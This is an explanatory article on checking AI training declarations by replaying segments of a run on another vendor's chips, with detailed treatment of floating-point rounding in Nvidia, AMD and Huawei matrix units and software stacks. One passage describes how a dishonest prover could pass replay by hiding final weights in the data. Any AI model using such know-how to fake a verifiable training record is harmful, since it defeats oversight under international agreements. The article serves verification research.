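# Checking an AI training run by repeating it on a different vendor's chips

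## Checking a training run by repeating part of it

Training replay is a method for checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer, called the prover, hands over a record of the run. An inspector, called the verifier, then repeats some of the recorded steps to see whether they lead to the recorded results. Researchers have proposed replay mainly for international agreements on AI, under which a state might have to show that a model was trained on permitted data, or with an amount of computing under a set limit.

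The method is simplest when both parties use the same chips, but often they would not. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes training a language model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards, which are AI accelerators from the Chinese company Huawei. The lab used MindSpore, a training framework from the same ecosystem. Suppose an agreement required the lab to declare that run, and the verifier owned or trusted only graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The verifier could load the declared data and starting weights onto the Nvidia machines and carry out the declared steps. Even if the lab's declaration were entirely true, the resulting weights would almost certainly differ from the declared ones in their last digits. The verifier would then have to work out whether the mismatch came from the chips or from a false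 declaration.

### The replay procedure

A model's weights are numbers, and training changes them in many small steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, measure the error, and compute the gradient, which is how each weight should change to reduce the error. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights. The developer saves a checkpoint from time to time, and the steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment.

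Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted replay to arms control from "proof of learning", a scheme that Jia and colleagues had designed for settling who owns a model. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The prover keeps a transcript of the run. It contains the code and settings, the random seed (the number from which the software derives all its "random" choices), the training data in order of use, and the checkpoints. A checkpoint has to include the optimizer's state as well as the weights, because common optimizers such as Adam carry running averages from one step to the next.
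2. The prover gives the verifier cryptographic hashes of the transcript. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It commits the prover to the contents without revealing them.
3. The verifier picks segments at random. Since the hashes are already in the verifier's hands, the prover cannot go back and repair only the segments that the verifier picked.
4. The prover supplies the data and checkpoints for those segments inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both parties trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The verifier confirms that the files match the hashes and reruns each segment from its opening checkpoint.
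5. The verifier compares the replayed closing checkpoint, W′, with the declared one, W. In the rule that Shavit takes from Jia and colleagues, the segment passes if the distance ‖W − W′‖ is smaller than some ε, which depends on the noise of reproduction and on the number of steps in the segment.

The verifier repeats only part of the run because a full replay would take as much computing as the original. Deciding how many segments to repeat is a sampling problem. Short segments also help when the chips differ, because each replay starts from a declared checkpoint and differences caused by the chips rather than by cheating can grow only over one segment.

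Shavit also suggested that the prover commit to the settings and data batches before training starts, when nobody knows what weights it will produce. That makes it much harder to invent a training history that ends at the right weights. It is not obvious how to extend the idea to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training, because those data do not exist at the start.

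A matching replay does not quite prove that a declaration is honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that Choi and colleagues drew in 2023 between faithful and unique declarations. A declaration is faithful if running the declared steps produces the declared results. It is unique if nobody could in practice have produced a faithful declaration without doing the declared training. Replay tests only whether a declaration is faithful. A prover could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, and it would replay perfectly. Baker and colleagues therefore add constraints, such as verifiably random starting weights and data order, and a check that each checkpoint has "memorized" the data it saw most recently, but they caution that it is unclear which constraints would be enough.

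Replay is still a proposal, and nobody has yet built the facilities it depends on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the mutually trusted computing infrastructure it needs "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters among the open engineering problems, and Shavit had earlier warned that keeping such clusters compatible with the prover's training could be quite challenging.

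Baker and colleagues also consider an honest prover whose training run does not replicate. They note that much large-scale training depends on both the specific hardware product and random behavior in the hardware. They propose either eliminating each source of variation, possibly at significant cost, or modeling it statistically so that the verifier can distinguish it from signs of cheating. In some of Choi and colleagues' training experiments, which they cite, the random variation was small compared with the signs of non-compliance. They give no comparable result for a change of hardware product, which occurs when a verifier repeats an Ascend run on Nvidia GPUs.

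### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

The differences begin with how computers store numbers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two, with a sign, a significand that holds the leading digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. For instance, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². AI training uses several formats that divide their bits differently between the exponent, which determines range, and the significand, which determines precision. Shorter formats save memory and time.

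| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 57,344 |

Most numbers fall between two values that the format can hold, so the chip has to round. One third becomes about 0.33333334 in FP32 and about 0.33398 in BF16. The gap between neighboring values is called the unit in the last place, and it doubles each time the number passes a power of two. In BF16 the gap is 0.0078 just above 1 but 2 just above 256. Rounding to the nearest value introduces an error of at most half a unit in the last place, which can be sizeable when the number is large.

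Because the chip rounds after each addition, the order of the additions matters. Take the sum 256 + 1 + 1 in BF16, which can hold 256 and 258 but not 257:

- From left to right, 256 + 1 gives 257, exactly halfway between two available values. The usual rule for ties picks the one whose last significand bit is zero, here 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again.
- Starting from the right, 1 + 1 gives 2, and 256 + 2 gives 258, with no rounding at all.

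The two answers differ by one unit in the last place because floating-point addition is not associative. Chips commonly multiply in a short format and keep the running sum in FP32, which makes the errors far smaller but doesn't remove them. The same thing happens in FP32 if you replace 256 with 16,777,216.

Training consists largely of such sums. China Telecom's 285-billion-parameter model represents each token, or piece of text, as a list of 4,096 numbers, and multiplying that list by a matrix of weights means adding up 4,096 products for every number in the output. An accelerator splits these products into blocks, sums the blocks in parallel and then combines the partial sums. How it splits them depends on the chip and the program it runs, so two chips may add the same products in different orders. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a verifier who gets 258 where the prover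 declared 256 has no evidence that the prover did anything wrong.

### Same chip, newer chip, other vendor's chip

If the order of every addition stays fixed, the rounding errors repeat exactly and the replay is bit-exact. This is often possible on identical chips with identical software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests of inference (running a finished model) on various Nvidia GPUs. Even without special deterministic settings, the outputs were bitwise identical as long as the chip model, software versions, number format and division of the model across chips stayed the same.

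There are exceptions. On Nvidia's GH200, also in inference, *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) found that a rerun in BF16 matched bit for bit at only 30% of text positions. Turning on the deterministic mode in PyTorch, the most common framework for this work, did not help. The cause was one routine for the attention operation in cuDNN, an Nvidia library. Disabling that routine made the reruns match at every position, including across separate machines. Changes in workload can also make reruns differ. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation in language-model outputs to the number of requests a server processes together, which changes how the software groups its sums. With kernels (the programs that carry out single operations on a chip) that no longer depended on that number, 1,000 repeated runs of the model Qwen3-8B gave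 identical outputs.

Training is harder to reproduce exactly than inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, identifies the usual cause as atomic additions, instructions that let many threads add to one memory location in whatever order they arrive. DeepSeek avoided this by writing deterministic kernels for its whole training process. The Chinese company Meituan also used deterministic computation for an earlier model. According to Meituan's *LongCat Flash Chat* model card, this guarantees exact reproducibility and exposes silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware changes a number without any error message. Developers therefore have their own reasons to make training repeatable. This would also help verifiers, but only if the prover used deterministic kernels in the original run. If the order of addition varied randomly in that run, a replay will not reproduce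 it, even on the same machines.

Even moving to a newer chip from the same vendor breaks the conditions for a bit-exact match. The Nvidia inference tests had to hold the chip model fixed, among other things, and the experimenters attributed the variation to software and to the layout of the Tensor Cores, Nvidia's matrix units, rather than to manufacturing defects. PyTorch's deterministic mode does not solve this because, as *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out, its guarantee covers only one software release on one platform. However, the verifier still has the vendor's programming system and can often run the prover's code with few changes.

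Chips from different vendors have much less in common. An Ascend chip multiplies matrices in Huawei's own Cube unit. Huawei's CANN software supplies the compiler and the library of operations, and its HCCL library handles communication between chips, as NCCL does for Nvidia, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). Porting code between the two systems can mean rewriting parts of the computation. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image and language model that was trained entirely on Ascend but started from GPU code. The port required rebuilding some attention modules on Huawei's native kernels and replacing a fused GPU kernel in the mixture-of-experts layers with a different matrix operation. A verifier replaying an Ascend run on Nvidia chips would face the same job in reverse. The replacement kernels can be mathematically equivalent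 to the originals and still add numbers in a different order.

When a replay is bit-exact, the verifier can simply hash the new checkpoint and compare the hash with the commitment. This doesn't work across vendors, because a single differing bit produces an entirely different hash. The verifier instead needs the declared weights themselves inside the trusted cluster, and a rule for how far apart two honest results may be.

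### Which developers train on which chips

Until recently, a verifier with Nvidia GPUs could have checked most of the important runs. Nvidia is still the most common choice among developers who disclose their chips. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues searched the public documentation of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, and no usable sign of any chip for at least 40%.

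Large-scale training on Chinese chips has grown quickly in 2026. As late as June 17, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have completed pre-training, the most demanding phase, on domestic chips. On June 30, Meituan released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, states that the whole training run, on more than 35 trillion tokens, used "AI ASIC superpods", but doesn't name the vendor. The Chinese technology outlet 数智前线, in *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), reported that Meituan used about 50,000 Huawei Ascend chips. That fits the account by 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, which mentions work on fault handling in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. The same account reports that Meituan used deterministic operators and bitwise consistency checks during training,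 so exact repetition looks like a practical goal on Chinese chips too, as long as the chips stay the same.

数智前线 also reports that iFlytek trained its Spark models on Ascend and that Baidu trained Ernie 5.1 on its own Kunlun chips. Reports conflict about DeepSeek's V4. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained it on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei hardware, while 数智前线 cites reports that DeepSeek trained it only on Nvidia hardware and used Huawei's chips only for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a report in the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend.

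Shen attributes the shift to American export controls and to Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. The controls may also prevent a Chinese verifier from buying the newest Nvidia chips to check an American run.

An American training run would not necessarily use Nvidia chips either. Google trains on its own TPUs, and public reports link both OpenAI and Anthropic to Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, although neither company discloses which hardware trained which model. Some developers have used chips from more than one vendor to train a single model. Ríos and colleagues list Amazon's Nova Pro, trained on Trainium and Nvidia hardware, and Baidu's older Ernie 3.0 Titan, trained on Ascend and Nvidia hardware. For such a model, a declaration would have to state which chips ran each segment before the verifier could know how large a difference to expect.

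## How matrix units on different chips round and add

How large a difference to expect depends first on the matrix unit, the circuit that does most of the arithmetic in training. Nvidia calls its version the Tensor Core, AMD the Matrix Core and Huawei the Cube unit. All of them carry out the same operation on small blocks of numbers:

D = AB + C

A and B are the blocks to multiply, typically in a short format such as BF16, and C is a running total, typically in FP32. Each number in the result is a sum of products:

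d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ

One instruction adds only a few products per output, often 16. Longer sums take many rounds, with the d from each round used as the c in the next. The 4,096-product sums in China Telecom's model would take 256 rounds of 16 products.

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, fixes the result of each individual addition and multiplication. Matrix units mostly don't follow it when they work with short formats. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain that rounding after every step, as the standard requires, would take relatively expensive circuits, and that AI workloads tend to tolerate small errors. Each vendor has therefore taken its own shortcuts, mostly without documenting them.

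Outsiders have learned about these shortcuts through experiments. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the rules for Nvidia's chips from Volta (2017) to Blackwell and for two generations of AMD chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) repeats the work for AMD, adds an older generation, and concludes that no software setting can make the matrix units of different devices produce matching results. A verifier can only allow for the differences or imitate the other chip's arithmetic in software.

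### Nvidia's fused sum

A Tensor Core adds a whole group of products to c in one go. For the 16-bit formats, Xie and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The unit multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and c.
3. It shifts all the other terms to line up with that exponent, keeps a fixed number of fractional bits, and drops the rest.
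4. It adds the shifted terms exactly.
5. It converts the total to FP32 and drops any bits that don't fit.

Since step 4 is exact, the order of the terms within a group doesn't affect the result. Rounding happens in step 3, where a term much smaller than the largest one loses its last digits or disappears. Volta keeps 23 fractional bits, Ampere (the A100 generation) keeps 24, and Hopper (the H100 generation) and Blackwell keep 25.

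Khattak and Mikaitis found that the number of products added at a time has also grown, from 4 on the V100 to 8 on the A100 and 16 on the H100. A sum of 4,096 products is therefore rounded 512 times on an A100 and 256 times on an H100, even if the software feeds both chips the same numbers in the same order.

The result can depend on a product's factors as well as its value. A Tensor Core adds the exponents of the two factors to get the exponent of the product, so 1 × 2.25 gets a higher exponent than 1.5 × 1.5, although both equal 2.25. With 1 × 2.25, it therefore shifts the other terms one place further and loses one more bit. When Khattak and Mikaitis added two products, each equal to 2⁻²³, to 2.25 on a V100, the result was 2.25 + 2⁻²² with 1.5 × 1.5 and 2.25 with 1 × 2.25.

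A fused sum can fall when one of its terms rises. Fasi and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, identified this problem in adders that skip the intermediate normalization. On a V100, suppose c is 1 − 2⁻²⁴ and there are four products of 2⁻²⁴. The shift keeps all four products, and the result is 1 + 2⁻²³. If c rises to exactly 1, its exponent goes up by one, the shift discards all four products, and the result is 1. A tiny difference in an input, such as one left over from an earlier operation on another chip, can therefore change the output in either direction.

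The native FP8 instructions on Hopper and the related Ada Lovelace chips keep only 13 fractional bits. If the largest product is 1, every product smaller than about 0.00012 is lost. PyTorch's *Some Matrix Multiplication Engines Are Not As Accurate As We Thought* attributes such narrow accumulators to hardware efficiency. Xie and colleagues report that this loss reduced the accuracy of a model DeepSeek trained on Hopper, and that DeepSeek avoided it by accumulating in full FP32 on the chip's general-purpose cores. Nvidia returned to 25 bits with Blackwell.

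A single H100 can also produce two different results for the same FP8 multiplication. Nvidia's programming interface offers more than one instruction for it, and Khattak and Mikaitis found that they use different circuits. One uses the native FP8 unit, which has 13 bits. The other converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the FP16 unit, which has 25 bits, splits the products into two interleaved groups and adds c only at the end. A declaration of only "FP8 on H100" would therefore not specify the arithmetic, and the verifier would need the compiled kernels or at least a list of their instructions.

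### AMD's three designs

AMD has changed how its matrix units round and add with each generation of CDNA, its data-center architecture. The MI100 (CDNA1) has the most accurate design. Khattak and colleagues found that it adds four FP16 products (or two BF16 products) to c exactly, then rounds once to the nearest FP32 value.

CDNA2, used in the MI210 and MI250, works more like a conventional processor. It rounds each product to FP32 and rounds to the nearest value after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Most instructions take products in groups of four, add them in pairs, add the two sums together, and then add that result to the running total. Some older BF16 instructions use groups of two.

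CDNA3, in the MI300 series, uses fused summation as Nvidia does, with 8 products at a time and 24 fractional bits, but it adds c last. To line up c with the total of the products, the unit shifts one of them and rounds down in doing so, toward minus infinity. For positive numbers this is the same as dropping the extra bits, but it makes negative numbers more negative.

Xie and colleagues show how large an error rounding down can cause. They computed 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 in FP16, with the last term as c. The answer should be −0.000001. A Tensor Core would return 0, but CDNA3 returns −0.25. Beside products this large, the smallest step the unit can represent is 0.25, so rounding down turns any negative number closer to zero than that into −0.25. CDNA2 would get this sum right because under its rules the two products cancel before c is added.

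The table sets out the rules for 16-bit inputs and FP32 output. The V100 accepts FP16 only.

| Chip | Products per group | Fractional bits kept | Treatment of bits lost in the shift | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 23 | dropped | toward zero |
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | 24 | dropped | toward zero |
| Nvidia H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | dropped | toward zero |
| AMD MI100 | 4 (FP16), 2 (BF16) | all | none lost | to nearest |
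| AMD MI250 | 4 or 2, in pairs | FP32 after each addition | rounded to nearest | to nearest |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | dropped for products, rounded down when c joins | to nearest |

The direction of rounding matters because errors that always point the same way don't cancel. Nvidia's final truncation makes every inexact result slightly too small in magnitude, while rounding to nearest makes some too small and others too large. Khattak and colleagues used software models of the chips to multiply matrices of increasing size, with each input split into several FP16 or BF16 pieces. They found that the model of Nvidia's B200 had consistently larger errors than the AMD models and that the gap grew with the length of the sums, which they attribute to truncation.

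Rounding down on CDNA3 had little visible effect in that experiment because c was often larger than the new products, and the unit keeps more bits when it is. When Xie and colleagues made the products much larger than c, the errors were clearly biased toward negative values. The size of this bias in an MI300X replay would therefore depend on how large the products are relative to c in the training run.

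### The same four products on five chips

A small example shows how these rules produce different answers. Take the products 1, 2⁻²⁵, −1 and 0, with c = 0. The exact total is 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. All the inputs can be ordinary FP16 numbers, since 2⁻²⁵ is 2⁻¹² × 2⁻¹³. Applying the published rules to these products, and then to the same products in another order, gives the following results:

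| Chip | 1, 2⁻²⁵, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 2⁻²⁵, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻²⁵ |
| AMD MI100 | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻²⁵ |
| AMD MI250 | 0 | 2⁻²⁵ |
| AMD MI300X | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a matrix unit adds the products 1, 2⁻²⁵ and −1. The A100 aligns them all with the 1 and keeps 24 fractional bits. The small product needs a 25th, so the A100 drops it and returns 0. The H100 keeps that extra bit and returns 2⁻²⁵. The MI250 first adds 1 and 2⁻²⁵ and rounds the sum to the nearest FP32 value, which is 1, so adding −1 gives 0. If it adds 1 and −1 first, they cancel and it returns 2⁻²⁵, which matches the H100 but not the A100.

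Software often rounds the final total to BF16, which removes most differences of this size. Occasionally, though, the two chips' totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so they round to neighboring BF16 values and the difference becomes much larger.

The rules also help in checking published examples. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for repeating Nvidia matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. It opens with a sum that supposedly gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on the A100. The products 65,504 and −65,504 cancel, leaving two products of about 0.001 each. Both chips keep 24 fractional bits, so next to 65,504 neither can hold anything smaller than about 0.00195, and both should return 0. Hopper keeps a 25th bit, which would give 0.0020. The paper's later tests also found that the L40S's architecture adds in the same way as the A100's,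 so the example probably names the wrong chip.

### Very small and very large numbers

Numbers too close to zero for a format's normal encoding are called subnormal. They have fewer significant digits than other numbers, and some hardware, including the MI250, replaces them with zero to simplify the computation. In FP16, subnormal numbers are below 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. Khattak and colleagues found that the MI250 returns 0 when it multiplies 2⁻²⁴ by 1. The other chips in the table return 2⁻²⁴.

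Gradients often fall in this range. According to Xie and colleagues, PyTorch's developers reported that FP16 training on CDNA2 may fail to converge for this reason, and they now convert FP16 numbers to BF16 for the backward pass, the stage that computes gradients. An honest replay of an Nvidia chip's FP16 run on an MI250 could therefore lose entire gradient values. A BF16 run would hardly be affected, because BF16 numbers become subnormal only below 2⁻¹²⁶.

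The chips also differ in how they handle products too large for FP32. FP32 cannot hold 2¹²⁸ or more, but the product of two BF16 numbers can be that large. On an Nvidia chip, such a product causes no error as long as the final total fits in FP32. When Badash and colleagues had an Ampere chip add 2¹²⁸, −2¹²⁸ and 2¹²⁷, it correctly returned 2¹²⁷. CDNA2 and CDNA3 turn each of the two larger products into infinity. Infinity minus infinity has no defined value, so the result is "not a number" (NaN), which spreads to everything computed from it.

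Values in a healthy training run should rarely get near 2¹²⁸. But if a NaN appears in the replay and not in the declaration, the verifier should check both chips' overflow rules before suspecting the prover.

### How the experiments work

In these experiments, Xie and colleagues treated the matrix unit as a black box and chose inputs whose results would reveal one property at a time.

One way to find the order of addition is to put a huge number X in one position, −X in another and the same tiny number y everywhere else. Every y that joins the sum before X and −X cancel disappears, so dividing the output by y gives the number that joined afterward. Repeating this with X and −X in different positions shows which terms the unit adds together first. The procedure builds on FPRev, an earlier tool that Xie, Gao and colleagues describe in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware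 Implementations*.

Researchers found the precision of a fused sum by adding 1, −1 and a small number, and halving the small number until it vanished from the result. To find the rounding mode, they created four totals, two positive and two negative, that lay a quarter and three quarters of the way between neighboring values. A unit that rounds down, for example, moves all four totals toward minus infinity, while one that truncates moves them toward zero.

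Badash and colleagues used similar tests. On Ampere, they looked for sets of terms that could cancel without affecting the rest of the sum. Apart from single terms, they found only one such set, consisting of c and the first eight products. This confirmed that Ampere handles 16 products in two steps of eight. Hopper handles all 16 in one step.

Tests like these can only detect features that somebody thought to look for, and earlier models of the chips missed some. Khattak and Mikaitis simulated several of these models and compared the results with those of real GPUs on 100,000 random FP16 inputs. The model from *FTTN* (Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of Nvidia and AMD chips, gave different results from the V100 in 45% of cases and from the A100 in 15.5%. Khattak and Mikaitis had to fill a gap in the V100 model with an assumption, so the 45% is only a rough guide. The earlier work had overlooked,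 for example, how the chips treat products such as 1.5 × 1.5.

The newer studies therefore use random inputs as well. They run the same inputs through the model and the chip, investigate any mismatch, correct the model and repeat. Xie and colleagues tested every instruction on more than a million sets of inputs and ended with bit-for-bit agreement, apart from the internal encoding of some NaNs. Khattak and Mikaitis used 10 million inputs for most of their tests and up to 100 million for BF16. Both studies tested individual matrix instructions and did not replay any training.

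Rare errors can survive even a million tests. While refining their model of the MI300X, Khattak and colleagues found one mismatch in a million FP16 inputs, corrected it, and later found another in 1.25 million. The final version passed 10 million. They also calculated how much such a result can establish. If N random tests produce no mismatch, and every mismatch rate was equally plausible beforehand, then with probability 1 − ε the true rate lies below

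p = 1 − ε^(1/(N+1)) ≈ ln(1/ε) / (N + 1)

For ε = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10⁷, this gives an upper limit of about 1.4 mismatches per million. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices produces about 4.3 billion results, each from 16 products, so nearly 6,000 of them could be wrong at that rate. The true number may well be zero, but training data do not look like the random test inputs. A verifier who wanted bit-exact agreement over a whole segment would need far more testing than this, preferably on numbers taken from real training runs.

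Written descriptions can also contain mistakes. Xie and colleagues state that CDNA3 keeps 31 fractional bits when it shifts the total of the products to line up with a larger c. Khattak and colleagues measured 32, and found that the code published with *MMA-Sim* also uses 32. They also found exact addition on the MI100, where *FTTN* had reported only three extra bits. For a treaty annex or an inspection manual, tested code would be a safer reference than a prose description.

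### Huawei's Cube unit

All of this work concerns Nvidia and AMD chips. Nobody appears to have published a bit-accurate model of Huawei's Cube unit, so the table above has no equivalent for the chips that trained China Telecom's model.

Huawei describes the Cube unit as multiplying FP16 numbers and accumulating the results in FP32. This is not enough to predict the unit's output, because the same description fits the V100, the A100, the H100 and all three AMD designs, which add in six different ways. A verifier would also need to know how many products the unit adds at a time, how many bits it keeps after the shift, at what point it adds c and which way it rounds.

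The existing tests could probably answer these questions. Badash and colleagues believe their tests capture the basic design choices behind this kind of unit, and they name other vendors' accelerators as a next step. Testing an Ascend chip would require access to one, low-level control over its matrix instructions, and many rounds of random testing. Each generation would also have to be tested separately, as AMD's record shows.

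Ascend chips also have settings that change the arithmetic. On newer models, the HF32 mode shortens FP32 inputs before the Cube unit multiplies them, which makes the calculation faster but less precise. Another setting determines whether a result that is too large becomes the largest number the format can hold (saturation mode) or infinity, as on an Nvidia chip. An overflow that would be obvious immediately as infinity can go unnoticed in saturation mode. A prover would have to declare both settings.

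### When one chip lacks the other's number format

So far, both chips have started from the same inputs. This is not possible if the prover used a number format that the verifier's chip doesn't support. The verifier then has three main options.

**A chip without FP8 can use a wider format.** Every FP8 number is also an FP16 number, so converting the inputs to FP16 loses nothing. Only the addition changes, because it now follows the rules of the FP16 unit. The same happens on an H100 when a program uses the instruction that converts FP8 to FP16. Xie and colleagues recommend such a conversion on Hopper because it gives more accurate results. The added accuracy is a drawback for a verifier, because the replay will not reproduce the errors that the narrow FP8 unit made in the original run.

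**Substituting a similar format of the same or smaller size** changes the inputs. Rounding an FP16 number to BF16 can alter it by up to about 0.4%, and rounding it to E4M3, the more precise version of FP8, can alter it by up to about 6%. The difference between the A100 and the H100 in the example above was about 0.000003% of the largest term. A replay that substitutes one short format for another therefore runs a noticeably different calculation, and a tolerance wide enough to accept it would also accept many false declarations.

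The Cube unit in Huawei's older Ascend 910A cannot multiply FP32 matrices directly. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits, counting the leading 1, and an FP16 number has 11. Software can therefore represent each FP32 number as the sum of three FP16 numbers, with suitable scaling, multiply the pieces separately and add up the results. This takes up to nine multiplications instead of one. The result can be close to that of a true FP32 multiplication, but it won't match bit for bit, because the pieces go through a different series of roundings. The alternative is to do the work on the chip's slower general-purpose circuits.

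Formats with the same name are not always the same. The MI300X and Nvidia's chips both support a format called E4M3, but its largest value is 240 on the MI300X and 448 on Nvidia's chips. The same eight bits usually represent half the value on the AMD chip. FP8 training normally stores a scale factor with each block of numbers, so the verifier can easily correct for this by keeping the bits and doubling the scale factor. The addition still differs, because the MI300X keeps 24 fractional bits and Hopper's native FP8 unit keeps 13.

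TF32 also has a misleading name. It occupies 32 bits in memory, but Tensor Cores and CDNA3 ignore the last 13. The MI250 has no TF32 mode, so to replay a TF32 run on it, a verifier would have to set those 13 bits to zero and then use the ordinary FP32 instructions. Otherwise, the replay would be more precise than the original and would not match it.

The newest formats differ more. Nvidia's Blackwell supports NVFP4, Nvidia's own four-bit format, in which every 16 numbers share a scale factor. The more widely standardized MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports FP8, MXFP4, and HiF8, an eight-bit format that Huawei designed. HiF8 varies how it divides bits between exponent and significand. Numbers near 1 get three stored significand bits, and very large or very small numbers get fewer, which extends the format's range.

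Nvidia's chips have no HiF8 instructions, but every HiF8 number fits exactly into BF16. A verifier could therefore write software that rounds to HiF8 at the same points as the original run and then multiplies in BF16. The verifier's inputs to each multiplication would then be as precise as the prover's. The remaining difference would come from how the Cube unit adds HiF8 products, which nobody outside Huawei seems to have measured.

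## How compilers, kernels and communication libraries change the numbers

A matrix unit determines only how one small group of products is added. Software determines which groups the unit receives, in what order, and what happens to the totals afterward. Two runs on identical chips can therefore give different results if their software differs. Replaying a run on another vendor's chips changes both the software and the hardware.

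Developers usually write training code in a framework such as PyTorch. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel from the vendor's software stack, which is CUDA on Nvidia's chips and CANN on Huawei's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, a Huawei report on training an image and language model on Ascend, match up the main parts roughly like this:

| Job | CUDA (Nvidia) | CANN (Huawei) |
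|---|---|---|
| Ready-made kernels for standard operations | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Templates for building new kernels | CUTLASS | Ascend C, high-level interface |
| Low-level kernel programming | CUDA C | Ascend C, low-level interface |
| Optimizing a whole network | TensorRT | Graph Engine |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

CUDA has a separate library for matrix multiplication, cuBLAS. The matching parts of different vendors' software do the same jobs, but no common standard sets the order in which they add numbers or where they round.

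### One transformer layer

A language model consists of dozens of similar layers, and software affects the rounding at every stage of each one. A typical layer first normalizes each token's list of numbers, then multiplies the result by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes their values accordingly. More matrix multiplications follow, with a nonlinear function between them.

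Normalization divides each number in a list by the list's root mean square. The chip has to square perhaps 4,096 numbers, add the squares and take a square root. On an Nvidia GPU this happens on general-purpose cores, where the kernel sets the order in which the squares are added. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that this order changes between PyTorch versions. Nvidia's compiler also replaces the division with multiplication by a reciprocal, which rounds differently.

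For a matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into tiles and assigns them to different cores. Usually one core adds all 4,096 products for an output number in sequence. If there are too few tiles to keep every core busy, the kernel may split each sum across several cores, a technique called split-K. With four splits, four cores each add 1,024 products, and a final step adds the four partial sums. The last digits of the result can then differ from those of a single pass.

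cuBLAS contains many such kernels and selects one according to the shape of the matrices, the number format and the library version. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the selection and had to record it shape by shape for each GPU model. Some software instead times several algorithms and keeps the fastest. PyTorch offers this as an option for cuDNN, for users who don't need separate runs to match. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, cite a case in which GPU software alternated between four algorithms for the same convolution, an operation common in image models. One of them used Fourier transforms, so even the individual multiplications were different.

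On an Ascend chip, the kernel must manage more of the data movement than on an Nvidia GPU. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes how the kernel copies blocks of both matrices from main memory into one buffer, then into two smaller ones that feed the Cube unit. The size of these buffers limits the choice of tiles. A tiling that suits an Nvidia GPU may not fit, and Huawei's kernels may split long sums at different points than Nvidia's do.

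After a matrix multiplication, the kernel normally rounds each FP32 total to BF16 and writes it to memory for the next kernel. A fused kernel carries out several operations at once and can keep the intermediate result in FP32. Suppose one operation squares the BF16 number 1.0078125 and the next subtracts 1.015625, also a BF16 number. The exact square is about 1.015686. Separate kernels round it to 1.015625, so the subtraction gives 0, while a fused kernel gives about 0.000061. The fused answer is more accurate, but a verifier who computes it won't match a prover whose software ran the operations separately.

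Compilers can also change results by using fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. They can use it where a programmer wouldn't expect it. Cankaya found that Nvidia's compiler had merged a multiplication in one function of the attention kernel FlashAttention-2 with an addition in another.

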